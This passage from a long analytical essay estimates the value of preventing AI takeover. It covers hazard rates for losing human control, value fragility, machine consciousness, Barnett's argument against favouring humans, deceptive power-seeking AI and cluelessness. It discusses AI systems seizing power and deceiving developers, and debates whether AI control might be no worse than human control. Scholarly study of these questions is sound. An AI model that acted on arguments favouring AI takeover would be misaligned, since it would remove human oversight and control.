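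For takeover, the assumption matters a lot if human control would end soon. A 10% risk of losing control per century still leaves about a third of the later gain. But if control would last a hundred years on average, only about one in 22,000 of the worlds that avoided a takeover today would still be under human control when the model's count begins.

### Why the lowest hazard rates dominate

When the hazard rate is uncertain, the expected length of human control is the probability-weighted average of the durations implied by each possible rate. Using the average rate instead underestimates it. Suppose the rate at which human control ends is equally likely to be one in a hundred, one in ten thousand or one in a million per year, and AI control never reverts. The expected durations are 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 years, which average about 337,000 years. The average rate is about one in 300 per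 year, which would imply a duration of only about 300 years.

This is because a high rate matters mainly in the early years. If the rate is one in a hundred per year, control has almost certainly ended within a thousand years. If humans are still in control after a thousand years, the rate is very probably one of the lower two, and the chance of losing control in the following year is only about one in 21,000. If they are still in control after 100,000 years, the rate is almost certainly one in a million. The estimated risk falls over time, even though the true rate never changes, because the longer control lasts, the stronger the evidence that the rate is low.

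The economist Martin Weitzman found the same pattern for interest rates. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), he argued that people who are uncertain about future interest rates should use the lowest possible one to value benefits in the very distant future. Economists have disputed whether his method of averaging was right. There is less to dispute with hazard rates, because the average of the survival probabilities is the overall probability that control survives. Tarsney makes this point about his own r.

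Someone with very little idea of the rate at which control ends might think it equally likely to fall within each factor of ten between one in a hundred and one in a billion per year. The middle of that range is about one in 300,000. But the expected duration is about 62 million years, and 90% of it comes from rates below one in 100 million. If the range went down to one in a trillion, the expected duration would be over forty billion years. The estimate depends almost entirely on the lowest rate included, and nobody has much evidence about what that should be.

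Space settlement makes the effect far stronger, because value then varies with up to the fourth power of 1/r. Tarsney assumes only modest minimum probabilities and doesn't specify the whole range of possible rates. If humans have at least a one in a thousand chance of settling space, and in that case at least a one in a thousand chance of a rate r no higher than one in a million per year, the research is worth at least 47 health programmes. This holds even with his very low estimate of what a million dollars can do.

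The same reasoning weakens Thorstad's challenge. He shows that a constant 20% risk per century makes safety work much less valuable than people think, but to rely on this result, one has to be very sure that the risk will stay constant. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk drops to one in ten million after two centuries. The 160,000 centuries from the earlier example then contribute 1,600 centuries in expectation, while the constant-risk case contributes about a tenth of a century.

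Preventing AI takeover makes a lasting difference only if the rate at which humans lose control (a) and the rate at which AI control reverts (b) are both low. If each independently has a one in a thousand chance of being extremely low, the chance that both are is one in a million. Uncertainty about the difference in value between human and AI control works differently from uncertainty about duration, because the value difference can be negative. Friedman and colleagues criticise Tarsney for assuming that the less spectacular possibilities for space settlement have a value of at least zero on average. If human control of the stars might be worse than AI control, a longer duration could increase the expected loss.

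### The range of results

The table gives the gain from preventing one takeover with certainty, in years of human control over a population the size of Earth's. The gain from work that only lowers the probability of a takeover by Δp is the table's figure multiplied by Δp.

| Assumption | Model | Gain in years |
|---|---|---:|
| 20% risk in every century | Thorstad | 500 |
| 20% risk for two centuries, then 0.1% | Thorstad | 80,000 |
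| Human control ends at 1 in 1,000 per year, AI control is permanent | Illustration | 1,000 |
| Human control ends at 1 in a billion per year, AI control is permanent | Illustration | 1 billion |
| Human control ends at 1 in a billion per year, AI control reverts at 1 in 1,000 | Illustration | 1,000 |
| 1% chance of a billion years, otherwise 1,000 | Illustration | 10 million |
| 1 in a billion chance of a billion years, otherwise 1,000 | Illustration | 1,001 |
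| The same, with 10²³ people if control lasts | Illustration | 10 trillion |
| Every factor of ten from 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion per year equally likely | Illustration | 62 million |

For safety research to match the health programme in expected value, the difference it makes has to last 83 million years in Tarsney's steady state model, or 7,400 years in his cubic growth model.

### Whether prevention makes permanent control more likely

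All these figures are based on the assumption that a world saved by safety work has the same prospects as any other world in which humans keep control, which may be false. Suppose half of all possible worlds are well run. They would avoid a takeover without any extra safety work, and would then have a 20% chance of keeping control for a billion years. The other half are badly run. They avoid a takeover only with extra safety work, and lose control a thousand years later anyway. Preventing a takeover then gains only a thousand years, because safety work makes a difference only in the badly run worlds. Estimating the gain from the average chance of permanent control across all the worlds, which is 10%, would give a hundred million years.

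The q in the calculation should therefore be the chance of permanent control in the worlds that safety work saves. Trammell points out that worlds that come close to disaster are probably badly coordinated, which suggests that this chance is lower than average. Barnett's demand for evidence of a durable improvement also applies here, because evidence that some civilisations could keep control for a billion years doesn't show that preventing a takeover this decade makes ours more likely to be one of them.

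However, humans can't keep control for a billion years if they permanently lose it in 2035. The sceptic in an imaginary dialogue by Friedman and colleagues accepts a similar point about extinction, that humanity must survive the next ten years to survive the next thousand. So preventing a takeover makes permanent control more likely unless the worlds it saves have no chance of it. The threshold is still one in a million on Earth, and it is hard to be that sure even a badly run world could never recover.

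Barnett would do better to argue that prevention can also do lasting harm. If people prevented a takeover by setting up a world government with a loyal AI army, they might make both permanent tyranny and permanent democracy more likely. Then q could rise without the future getting better on average.

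## How different human-controlled and AI-controlled futures are in value

If v is zero, meaning that the long-run future would go equally well under AI control, then preventing a takeover does not improve that future, however long humans might keep control. Prevention could still save everyone now alive, but that benefit would not grow with the length of the future.

Denkenberger thinks v can hardly be zero. For replacement to be only the local disaster that Barnett describes, he wrote, the human-controlled and AI-controlled futures would have to match in value to within one part in a billion. He suspected they would have to match even more closely, to within one part in 10⁵⁴.

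Barnett takes a figure of 10²³ lives from Bostrom, and the eight billion people now alive are 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ of that. If the AI future were worse by more than this fraction, the long-run loss would be larger than the loss of everyone now alive. Setting the limit at one part in a billion would be too loose, since a billionth of 10²³ is 10¹⁴ lives, or 12,500 times the present population. One part in 10⁵⁴ would be too strict, because eight billion is that small a share only of a future with nearly 10⁶⁴ lives, and even Bostrom's simulated minds come to about 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. The exact limit hardly matters, though, because two civilisations built by such different beings would be very unlikely to match in value to thirteen decimal places.

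### A difference needs a sign

Two futures can differ in value without our knowing which is better. Suppose an AI civilisation is equally likely to be 10% better or 10% worse than a human one. The two futures are then certain to differ by 10²² lives, as Denkenberger expects, but preventing a takeover is as likely to lose those lives as to gain them. The possible gains and losses average out, so the expected long-run value of preventing a takeover is zero.

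Denkenberger could reply that an average of exactly zero would also be a coincidence. If the chance that the AI civilisation is worse were 50.001% instead of 50%, the average difference would be 0.0002%, which is still 2 × 10¹⁷ lives. The arithmetic is correct, but hardly anyone's estimate of that chance is precise to a thousandth of a percentage point. Someone whose guess moves between 49% and 51% from one day to the next can't say whether the average is positive or negative.

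Not knowing which civilisation would be better still gives people some reason to keep control, because if they later found out, they could choose whether to hand over to the AI systems. In the example, they would match the AI civilisation in the half of cases where it is better and beat it by 10% in the other half, for an average gain of 5%. AI systems that had seized power might never offer humans that choice. The 5% is an upper limit because it assumes that people would find the right answer and act on it, and Adelstein doubts they would.

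Vasco Grilo suggests that the difference might fade, which is a separate problem for Denkenberger. Even if the two futures differ at first, the total difference could be small if they grow more alike. Suppose human control is 10% better in the first year and the advantage then shrinks by 1% a year. The total advantage is 0.1/0.01, or ten good years. For eight billion people, that is 80 billion years of life, or about a billion lives of eighty years. A takeover that killed everyone would then do more harm to people alive today than to all later generations together. This would not be true if the advantage lasted until people had settled other stars.

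Denkenberger also mentioned that the vast majority of people think an AI takeover would make the universe worse. Grilo asked whether dinosaurs would have said the same of their own extinction, which may have helped mammals and eventually humans to emerge. This is a fair warning against relying on the opinions of those who would be displaced. But humans aren't neutral judges of the dinosaurs' extinction either, because they benefited from it.

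### Value fragility

The best-known reason to expect AI control to be much worse than human control is value fragility, which Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) restates the essay's central claim that the future will be good only if somebody steers it towards a quite specific set of human values, and that getting those values even slightly wrong might lose all of the future's value.

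Carlsmith also gives a more general version. If two agents would have slightly different values after careful reflection, a future that one of them optimises very intensely will probably be worth little to the other. This is because agents with different goals can want the same things in ordinary circumstances but different things in extreme ones.

One of his examples is the difference between average and total utilitarianism. Average utilitarians want the average life to be as good as possible, while total utilitarians want the greatest sum of wellbeing. Both would cure a painful disease, but they might fill a galaxy very differently. An average utilitarian might create a thousand people with superb lives, worth 100 units of wellbeing each, while a total utilitarian might create 10²⁰ people whose lives were worth one unit each. A total utilitarian would consider the first galaxy almost a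 complete waste, because it would contain 10⁵ units out of a possible 10²⁰. An average utilitarian would consider the second galaxy a hundredth as good as the first.

The argument depends on the optimisation being extreme, and Carlsmith isn't sure that it would be. An AI might get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources and need the galaxies only for the last 1%. He also worries that the standard example of a misaligned AI, one that fills the universe with paperclips, makes fragility look more obvious than it is, because its values are very different from human ones rather than slightly different. A fairer test would be an AI that wanted to be helpful, harmless and honest but had slightly odd ideas of what those words meant.

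The loss could also be smaller if an AI cared enough about humans to leave them 1% of the stars. Someone who thinks twice as many happy people are twice as good would still consider 99% of the value lost, but someone who needs only a few galaxies for everything they hope humanity will achieve would lose almost nothing. People who mainly want to prevent suffering might not mind a universe of paperclips, because paperclips don't suffer. They would have more to fear from an AI that created vast numbers of worker minds and used pain to guide them.

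Barnett's 2024 post *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* attributes much of the pessimism about such AIs to the paperclip stereotype, based partly on a Twitter poll he ran. Agents with very different ultimate goals often have reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources. *Paperclips can't fight back* argues that spreading many diverse, individual intelligences through the universe is another such step. If so, even an AI with a pointless goal might fill space with minds. But those minds would exist because they were useful, so nothing would guarantee them good lives, and the AI might get rid of them once it no longer needed them.

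A harder problem for anyone who relies on fragility is that it may also apply between humans, as Carlsmith points out. If small differences in values can ruin an AI's future, the future your neighbour would build might also be worth little to you. Human control would then be nearly worthless by most people's standards, and v would be small because both futures were bad. Suppose a future is worth 100 if the right values guide it and 0 otherwise, and an AI-controlled future has a 5% chance of being guided by them. Then v is 25 if a human-controlled future has a 30% chance, but only 1 if it has a 6% chance.

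A large v therefore requires fragile values and also some reason to think that humans would come closer to the right ones. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about this. He expects that in many cases slightly different versions of the same person would end up with the same values on reflection, and he wouldn't be surprised if other people's ideal futures turned out to be pretty great by his own standards. Dylan Richardson, in a comment on Barnett's post, compares human moral progress to sand in an hourglass. Changes in culture and technology keep shaking up many people with different minds, who might all eventually fall through to the correct moral theory, while AI systems might be pebbles that never do. Richardson calls the analogy tentative, and it assumes that human values are moving towards something good.

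### Consciousness

Some people think an AI civilisation would be worthless even if it did everything a human one would do, because nobody in it would feel anything. Bostrom calls such a world "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this objection comes from a deep confusion. He sees no reason why brains should produce moral value that equally sophisticated computers could not. Many philosophers agree that consciousness depends on what a system computes, not on what it is made of, a view called functionalism.

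Even someone unsure about functionalism might not favour humans on average. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the AI systems would feel nothing, a 60% chance that their lives would be as valuable as ours, and a 10% chance that their lives would be five times as valuable, perhaps because engineers can design a mind to be happy. The average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.1, so the AI civilisation is worth 10% more than a human one. If the last possibility has only a 2% chance, and the chance of equal lives rises to 68%, the average is 0.78 and the AI civilisation is worth 22% less, so the comparison depends on an unlikely case that nobody knows how to assess.

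Richardson thinks Barnett is too confident both that the AI systems would be conscious and about what their minds would be like. He thinks their minds might be far stranger than ours, and his random guess is a 50% chance that they would have only brief mental states that begin and end with each task. They might form one enormous mind or countless tiny ones, or feel bursts of agony that stop only when a human gives positive feedback. Systems like that might never build a civilisation.

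Most minds in a human-controlled future might be digital, either because people had uploaded themselves or because they had built AI systems to live and work among them. People on both sides often overlook this and compare conscious humans with AI systems that may or may not be conscious. If computers can't be conscious, much of a human-controlled future would lack consciousness too, unless humans discovered this and cared enough to fix it. So evidence against machine consciousness would lower the value of both futures. It would increase v only if humans were more likely than the AI systems to notice that digital minds weren't conscious and do something about it.

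In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Christiano distinguishes between an AI whose welfare matters and an AI whose preferences we would be glad to see satisfied. An AI can be either without being the other. He thinks the preferences mostly matter more for the long-run future. An unfeeling AI that wanted flourishing lives might create trillions of them, while a conscious AI that wanted paperclips might make paperclips and add only one contented mind, its own.

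### Whether being human should count

Barnett also argued in 2025 that the usual case for delaying AI looks utilitarian but depends on an unstated preference for the human species. Utilitarians are supposed to care about wellbeing or satisfied preferences wherever they occur. If AI systems can have either, he argued, their replacing us would be more like one generation replacing another, in which everyone also dies, than like an asteroid strike. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the standard arguments to see whether they then seemed to favour an arbitrary group.

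Barnett thinks people should suspend judgement until somebody produces evidence, since an AI civilisation might be far more valuable than a human one or far less. He doesn't claim to have shown that the two would be equally good. He also doubts that people care much about the species as such. In his example, everyone now alive could have a hundred years in a utopia before dying painlessly and being replaced by conscious aliens, or two brutal years before dying in agony and being replaced by new humans. Barnett expects most people to choose the first. He is probably right, but we learn very little about v from the example, because it leaves out what the aliens and the new humans would go on to do.

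One of the better replies to Barnett was that AI systems are not just another generation. Parents share a large fraction of their values with their children, through genes and upbringing. It would be terrible if a generation suddenly stopped caring about almost everything its parents valued, which people expect of AI systems but not of their children. The commenter added that the living have obligations to their immediate descendants, which they have no right to trade away. Barnett answered that developers train AI systems on human writing and deliberately shape their behaviour, so real AI systems will not be arbitrary minds.

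Another commenter thought Barnett was drawing an arbitrary line himself, and asked why it is acceptable to value beings with preferences above plants and rocks if it is speciesist to value humans above AI systems. Barnett accepted that utilitarianism is arbitrary from a sufficiently neutral point of view. He said he was only asking what utilitarianism implies, because many people who want to delay AI claim to accept it.

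Barnett seems right that a consistent utilitarian can't prefer human control just because it is human. They need some further reason to expect less wellbeing under AI control. The rulers' goals could be such a reason, since a utilitarian could count every AI's happiness fully and still prefer whichever civilisation was trying to create happiness. But as Barnett often points out, most humans aren't trying to maximise happiness either, so the comparison is between two kinds of ruler that might produce it mainly as a by-product.

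An essay in Forethought's newsletter similarly argues that human values will shift dramatically over long periods anyway, which weakens the worry that handing over to AI systems that pursue the good would lead to a future alien to those values. The essay also proposes a compromise in which present values would govern nearby space and distant regions would be used to create as much value as possible. If value increases with the number of stars, impartial utilitarians would get nearly everything they want and everyone else would give up very little. An AI that had seized power would have less reason to agree to such a deal.

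### Which AI systems would take over

Christiano thinks the value of an AI-controlled future depends on what kind of AI controls it. He thinks people who welcome AI successors imagine them as our children, but could just as accurately imagine them as our corporations. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising profit, or some strange goal derived from profit, and it is far from obvious that this would have any value.

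Christiano also describes an unaligned AI that might be a good successor. Developers could simulate the Earth until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then show its inhabitants the real world and let them take over. They would be unaligned in the sense that nobody had designed them to do what humans want. Christiano calls the plan implausible, but these beings would have evolved much as we did, and he finds the golden rule a compelling reason to treat them as we would hope to be treated in their place. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* discusses how an AI can be unaligned and still be valuable, though Christiano would prefer an aligned one.

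A takeover may also be evidence that an AI has bad values, because it would usually mean that developers had tried and failed to make the system obey them, and perhaps that it had learned to deceive them. For this reason, one participant in a forum debate guessed that AI systems that had taken over would achieve only 10–30% of the value of human control. He guessed 50–90% for aliens, who would at least have evolved under pressures similar to those humans faced. His opponent didn't consider a takeover strong evidence of bad values, because people also lie about what they would do with power. Both said that they had not thought about the numbers for long.

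Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares AI rule with rule by a person or small group that had used AI to seize power. He thinks future AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human. He argues that humans fall far short of their own standards, and that current models are nicer, more patient, more honest and less selfish than humans. Evolution made people selfish, and life often rewards them for behaving badly, whereas developers can choose what they train a model on. But Davidson adds that future systems will be trained much more on economically valuable work and proportionally less on being helpful, harmless and honest, which could make them less nice.

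The ranking might reverse once we consider who would seize power. A human who took over the world would probably be unusually narcissistic, manipulative and callous. An AI that took over might have goals that no human would recognise. The discussion of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* adds that we are massively uncertain about what AI systems will value, while human values vary within a known range. This makes the effect of selecting for those who seize power worse for AI.

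Suppose decency follows a bell curve in both humans and AIs, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 for humans, and an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 30 for AIs. The typical AI is more decent than the typical human. But if only the least decent 5% of each group would seize power, the average human usurper would score about 29 and the average AI usurper about −2.

Even so, the alternative to an AI takeover may be a human dictatorship. Suppose an AI takeover would be worth 20, human dictatorship 10 and widely shared human control 60. If preventing the AI takeover leaves a 20% chance of dictatorship, the human future is worth 50 on average and v is 30. If it leaves a 90% chance, the human future is worth 15 on average and v is −5. Safety measures that work by giving one group control of everybody's AI systems could move the world from the first case towards the second.

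### Ranking one future and refusing to rank another

In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill challenges people who think that a future with a civilisation is better than an empty one, but that nobody can predict which civilised futures will be better than others. They can consistently work to prevent human extinction, but they can't say that preventing an AI takeover has predictable long-term benefits, because that would require predicting that a human civilisation will be better than an AI one.

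MacAskill argues that anyone willing to rank human-controlled futures against AI-controlled ones has no strong reason to refuse to rank a future dominated by the United States against one dominated by China. One objection is that human futures resemble one another far more than they resemble AI futures. MacAskill replies that he and Fin Moorhouse have found that human futures that are equally easy to imagine today probably vary dramatically in value.

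The first half of this argument is hard to reject. The second half has the same gap as Denkenberger's claim, since we can know that two human futures would differ dramatically without knowing which would be better. Somebody who thinks computers can't be conscious has a reason to prefer humans to AI systems, but that reason doesn't help them choose between Washington and Beijing. MacAskill would need to show that some feature we can see today, such as open debate or the absence of a dictator, reliably predicts better human futures, which seems quite plausible for some features. Barnett can accept the whole argument, because he doesn't claim to be able to rank any of these futures.

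MacAskill also doubts that extinction would leave our part of the universe empty. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth at more than 50%. If none did, he thinks there would still be a roughly 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this region. If both chances were exactly 50%, the region would have a 25% chance of staying empty. Preventing extinction would then be worth 75% less than the usual calculation implies if the replacements were as good as humans, the same reduction MacAskill gives as an example. If the replacements were more than a third better than humans, preventing extinction would do harm, since 0.75 × 4/3 = 1.

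Charlie Guthmann suggests in a comment on Barnett's post that, if aliens exist, humans who spread through space might take the place of civilisations that have not yet had time to evolve. The asteroid and AI would then differ only in degree, because somebody else may fill the gap left by the asteroid after hundreds of millions of years, while AI systems would fill it at once.

For somebody who thinks that all civilisations are equally good in expectation, preventing extinction therefore still has a quarter of its usual value, but preventing a takeover has almost none. The remaining value of preventing a takeover comes from the possibility that the AI civilisation would die out. If that had a 10% chance, and the region then stayed empty a quarter of the time, prevention would gain 2.5% of the future's value. This gain is small but clearly positive, assuming only that a civilisation is better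 than none.

### Four values for the difference

Suppose that human control would lead to 10¹⁷ lives, the total for a billion years on Earth, and that a takeover would kill all eight billion people now alive. A research programme that lowers the probability of takeover by 0.1 percentage points then saves eight million of those people in expectation, whatever happens later. The table adds these eight million lives to the long-run gain or loss.

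| Average advantage of human control, as a share of the future's value | Expected lives gained |
|---|---:|
| +50% | 50 trillion |
| +1% | 1 trillion |
| 0 | 8 million |
| −10% | −10 trillion |

If the average advantage of human-controlled futures over AI-controlled ones falls from +50% to +1%, preventing AI takeover becomes fifty times less valuable, but it is still worth far more than almost anything else a donor could fund. A fall from +1% to zero reduces its value by a factor of more than a hundred thousand. Prevention becomes harmful very slightly below zero, because an average advantage of −0.000008% is enough to cancel the eight million present lives saved. If the difference lasted only a thousand years, prevention in the −10% case would lose ten million future lives and save eight million present ones, so the two would nearly balance.

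The average can be positive even for someone who thinks human control is probably worse. If the only possibilities are +50% and −10%, the average is zero when the first has a probability of one in six, because 1/6 × 50 = 5/6 × 10. Someone who gives it 20% has an average of +2% and should expect prevention to gain two trillion lives. Someone who gives it 15% has an average of −1% and should expect prevention to lose one trillion.

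### Evidence that could change the estimate

Evidence about how AI systems behave is the easiest to collect. In January 2026, Barnett wrote that current models appear genuinely ethical and thoughtful in the vast majority of conversations, and that he saw no empirical basis for thinking this was a performance. That is a reason to expect decent values in a typical AI, but takeovers don't come from typical systems. If nine in ten systems were kind and the tenth seized power, the kindness of the others would have little effect on how it used that power.

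The systems that try to gain power in tests are therefore the most informative about v. Researchers could study why those systems seek power and whether they treat people decently once they have it. They could also test Davidson's worry about economic training by comparing versions of the same model with different amounts of it on long tasks in which dishonesty helps them succeed. If the difference was small, his comparison with an average human would look stronger. Because AI values are much less certain than human ones, such results could change the estimate for AI control a lot but would hardly affect the one for human control.

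Experiments could also help test value fragility. Researchers might give several models slightly different values, let them reflect on the same arguments for a long time and see whether their conclusions converged. They could run a similar experiment with people. If the models agreed with each other and the people agreed with each other, but the two groups disagreed, that would be evidence that human-controlled and AI-controlled futures differ greatly in value, though not of which would be better. If both groups reached the same conclusions, the difference would be much smaller, at least where the AI that took over was willing to reflect.

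Better evidence about consciousness would matter most if it identified which kinds of machine can feel and whether their experiences are good. A model's own statements about its feelings are weak evidence, because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing. Suppose researchers found that only machines with some expensive feature were conscious. An AI civilisation concerned only with efficiency would leave the feature out. Humans might be willing to pay for it, and if so, that would be a reason to prefer human control.

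## Whether tiny probabilities and billion-year forecasts should decide

Researchers could run such experiments within a few years, but the calculation those experiments would inform may cover the next billion years. Some people doubt that anyone knows enough to make credible estimates for it, and better forecasts would help with that doubt. Others would object even if the estimates were right, because they don't think a tiny chance of an enormous benefit should outweigh helping people who need it now.

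### Forecasting beyond a few decades

Barnett points out that people don't think in billions of years when they debate housing rules, choose medical treatment or consider going to war. Almost nobody would support a ruinous war because someone had calculated that it would bring enormous benefits over the next billion years. He attributes this to good sense about prediction rather than impatience or indifference to future generations. Researchers have plenty of data on housing and still disagree about what a policy will do in twenty or thirty years, so he doesn't find claims about billions of years credible.

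Most of the forecasting evidence that Tarsney reviews supports Barnett. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that expert political and economic forecasters often did little better than chance, and that their accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. In studies that compare shorter and longer forecasts, the longer ones are consistently less accurate. Fye and colleagues reported that long-term forecasts succeeded less often than random guesses. Societies may also be chaotic, like the weather, so that differences too small to measure lead to completely different outcomes.

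The evidence has limits, though. Tarsney notes that Tetlock's experts stayed significantly above chance even as their accuracy declined. "Long-term" in this research usually means ten years or more, and Tarsney knows of no set of forecasts that looked more than a century ahead.

How far ahead people can predict also depends on how fast the world is changing. In a comment on Barnett's post, Vasco Grilo said that if the world economy started growing ten times as fast, he would expect useful predictions to reach only a few years ahead instead of a few decades. It also depends on the question. Charlie Guthmann imagined going back five million years and predicting what humans would do to chimpanzees. He thought he would have got few of the details right, but might have guessed that humans would become dominant and, less confidently, that there would be fewer chimpanzees.

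### States that last once entered

Greaves and MacAskill think people can sometimes influence the distant future without forecasting its details. They call a state of the world persistent if the expected time before the world leaves it is extremely long. Suppose the world may soon settle into one of two persistent states, one much better than the other. Making the better one more likely improves the distant future, and doing so doesn't require predicting anything else about it. *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* adds that the world could enter some persistent states in the near future, which is the only period people would have to forecast in any detail.

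Nuclear waste is one of the few subjects on which people already think thousands of years ahead. Engineers can calculate how radioactive the waste will be in ten thousand years, though they can't predict who will live near it.

Greaves and MacAskill originally thought the most serious objection to strong longtermism was that effects fade over time, according to *The case for strong longtermism June 2021 update*. In the 2021 version, they worry more about their cost-effectiveness estimates, cluelessness and fanaticism.

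Their clearest example of a persistent state is human extinction. Their AI examples are an AI takeover and a dictator who passes his rule to a superintelligence that shares his goals. In both cases, a machine that can copy itself and watch everyone holds power, so they expect its rule to last as long as civilisation. This is a reason to think AI control would persist, but not yet a reason to think human control would.

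A world that has avoided one takeover is still unsettled, since humans could lose control later. Suppose safety work makes a takeover one percentage point less likely, and an unsettled world has a 10% chance of reaching secure human control. The work then makes secure human control only 0.1 percentage points more likely.

This calculation needs two forecasts. The first is that secure control would last once people had achieved it, and the case for this is largely about engineering, such as error correction. The second is a political forecast of what people will do over the next century or more, while the world is unsettled. Tetlock's experts struggled to make political forecasts even five years ahead. So appealing to persistent states answers much of Barnett's objection when the danger is extinction, but less of it when the danger is a takeover.

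Tarsney expects work against extinction to have longer-lasting effects than reforms of institutions or values, because later generations can undo reforms or could make the same reforms themselves. Preventing takeover seems to fall in between, because a takeover may be as hard to reverse as extinction, but human control depends on institutions that later generations could change.

### Cluelessness

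People may also have no idea which of their actions would make the distant future better. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguishes a simple form of this problem from a complex one.

In *Maximal cluelessness*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2019) illustrates simple cluelessness with a story. As a boy, Johann Kühberger reportedly saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Nobody at the time had more reason to expect the rescued child to become a tyrant than a benefactor. Greaves thinks people can treat such unforeseeable effects as equally likely to be good or bad, so that they cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction between simple and complex cluelessness and argues that the problem is worse than she believes.

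In complex cases, people have reasons on both sides, no good way to weigh them, and no guarantee that they cancel out. Bednets save children, which may increase the population, or may reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population may damage the environment or produce more inventions, and either could slightly change the risk of human extinction. The reasons Davidson gives for and against AI rule are just as hard to weigh.

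Mogensen thinks a single probability would overstate what anyone knows in such cases, so he represents a person's beliefs by a set of probabilities, all reasonable given the evidence. In the earlier case, a human-controlled future would be either 10% better or 10% worse than an AI-controlled one, 10¹⁷ lives are at stake, and a research programme lowers the probability of takeover by one in a thousand.

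| Probability that human control is better | Expected long-run lives gained |
|---|---:|
| 45% | −1 trillion |
| 49% | −200 billion |
| 51% | 200 billion |
| 55% | 1 trillion |

Someone whose best guess is 51% should expect the programme to gain 200 billion lives, but someone who considers everything from 45% to 55% reasonable can say only that the expected result lies between a loss of a trillion lives and a gain of a trillion. The programme might also save eight million people alive today, but that is far too few to change the sign of any figure in the table.

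For someone with such a range of probabilities, Mogensen defends the maximality rule, under which they should prefer one action to another only if every probability in the range gives it the higher expected value. In the example, they may either fund the programme or refuse to. He reaches the same result for a choice between bednets and the Make-A-Wish Foundation. The foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a sick child's wish, which is more than it costs to save a child's life with bednets. Mogensen also says that we lack good evidence that efforts to reduce extinction risk are effective.

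A choice can be clear even when estimates of its value vary widely. In the earlier example where human control was certainly better, the programme gained a million lives if control lasted a thousand years and a trillion if it lasted a billion years. Even a million lives is ten times what $400 million of bednets would save, so anyone choosing between the two should fund the programme. The estimates would include net harm only if people were also unsure whether human control is better, or whether safety work might make a takeover more likely.

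The maximality rule has its own problem, which is that it can let someone refuse a guaranteed profit. Mogensen illustrates this with a pair of bets from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose the chance of rain could reasonably be anything from 10% to 90%. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But each bet has a negative expected value for some probabilities in that range, so someone who follows the rule may turn down both, one after the other. People could instead judge every action by its worst expected value, but Mogensen thinks rationality can't require that much pessimism.

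*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* raises another difficulty, which is that no sharp line separates reasonable probabilities from unreasonable ones. Someone whose range starts at 49% may refuse to fund the programme in the table. If they decide that 49% and 50% are slightly too low and start the range at 51%, they have to fund it, because they would then expect to gain at least 200 billion lives. It seems odd that the decision should depend so heavily on where they draw a blurry line.

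*Should you go with your best guess* argues that indeterminate beliefs can still be a rational way to describe this kind of uncertainty. Greaves left the question open and, as Lewis (2023) notes in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, allowed that simply calculating the expected value might turn out to be right. Mogensen calls that approach naive.

Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable probabilities would make spending on AI safety as poor a use of money as its critics' argument requires. To get an estimate as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100, a twenty-fifth of what bednets save, they have to assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe is only 0.001% and that $1 billion would reduce that chance by only 0.001% of its size. But they count the catastrophe as at least as bad as extinction, so their argument is of little use to someone who doesn't know whether an AI civilisation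 would be worse than a human one.

Greaves and MacAskill also consider the possibility that people haven't thought of what matters most. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future might have spread Christianity by force, without imagining the benefits of science. They reply that people can include "everything I haven't thought of" as one possibility and still act reasonably on what they know. By that standard, the medieval planner also acted reasonably, but this gives us little reason to expect our own plans to turn out better.

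None of this clearly favours Barnett's alternative, because faster AI development would also affect the next billion years. He can leave those effects out if they cancel, as they do in the riverbank example. But if there are serious reasons on both sides, the expected value of faster development also ranges from negative to positive, and the maximality rule permits it without recommending it.

### Acting on a tiny chance

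People who agree on the probabilities may still disagree about how to act on them. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let a tiny probability of an enormous good outweigh a certain and substantial one. Is it fanatical to prevent a takeover for the sake of a one in a billion chance of permanent human control?

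Fanaticism may be right. The Global Priorities Institute's summary cites the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, along with Beckstead and Thomas, for the claim that people who reject it must accept implausible consequences. Greaves and MacAskill describe Beckstead and Thomas's argument, which relies on a series of small trades. A 90% chance of saving two thousand lives seems better than saving a thousand for certain. Each further trade cuts the remaining chance by a tenth and doubles the number of lives. After 197 trades, the chance is just under one in a billion and the payoff is about 2 × 10⁶² lives.

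Anyone who still prefers the original thousand must reject at least one of the trades, unless their preferences are circular. To reject fanaticism completely, they must hold that at some point in such a series even a vastly larger payoff can't make up for a slightly smaller chance. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and show that it leads to extreme risk aversion in some cases and in others makes the best choice depend on things the choice can't affect, such as how well life is going in a distant galaxy.

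On the other hand, a person who never ignores tiny probabilities is easy to exploit. A stranger could ask for their savings and promise an astronomical number of happy lives in return. However unlikely the person thought the promise was to be true, the stranger could raise the number until it outweighed their doubt. Tarsney points out that ignoring very small probabilities is an old idea, and philosophers including Petra Kosonen have discussed whether longtermism depends on taking such probabilities seriously.

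But it is hard to state a good rule for ignoring tiny probabilities. If people ignore anything less likely than one in a million, a chance slightly above that limit counts in full and one slightly below it counts for nothing. Worse, someone who faced a million separate dangers, each with a one in ten million chance of killing them, would ignore a total risk of nearly 10%.

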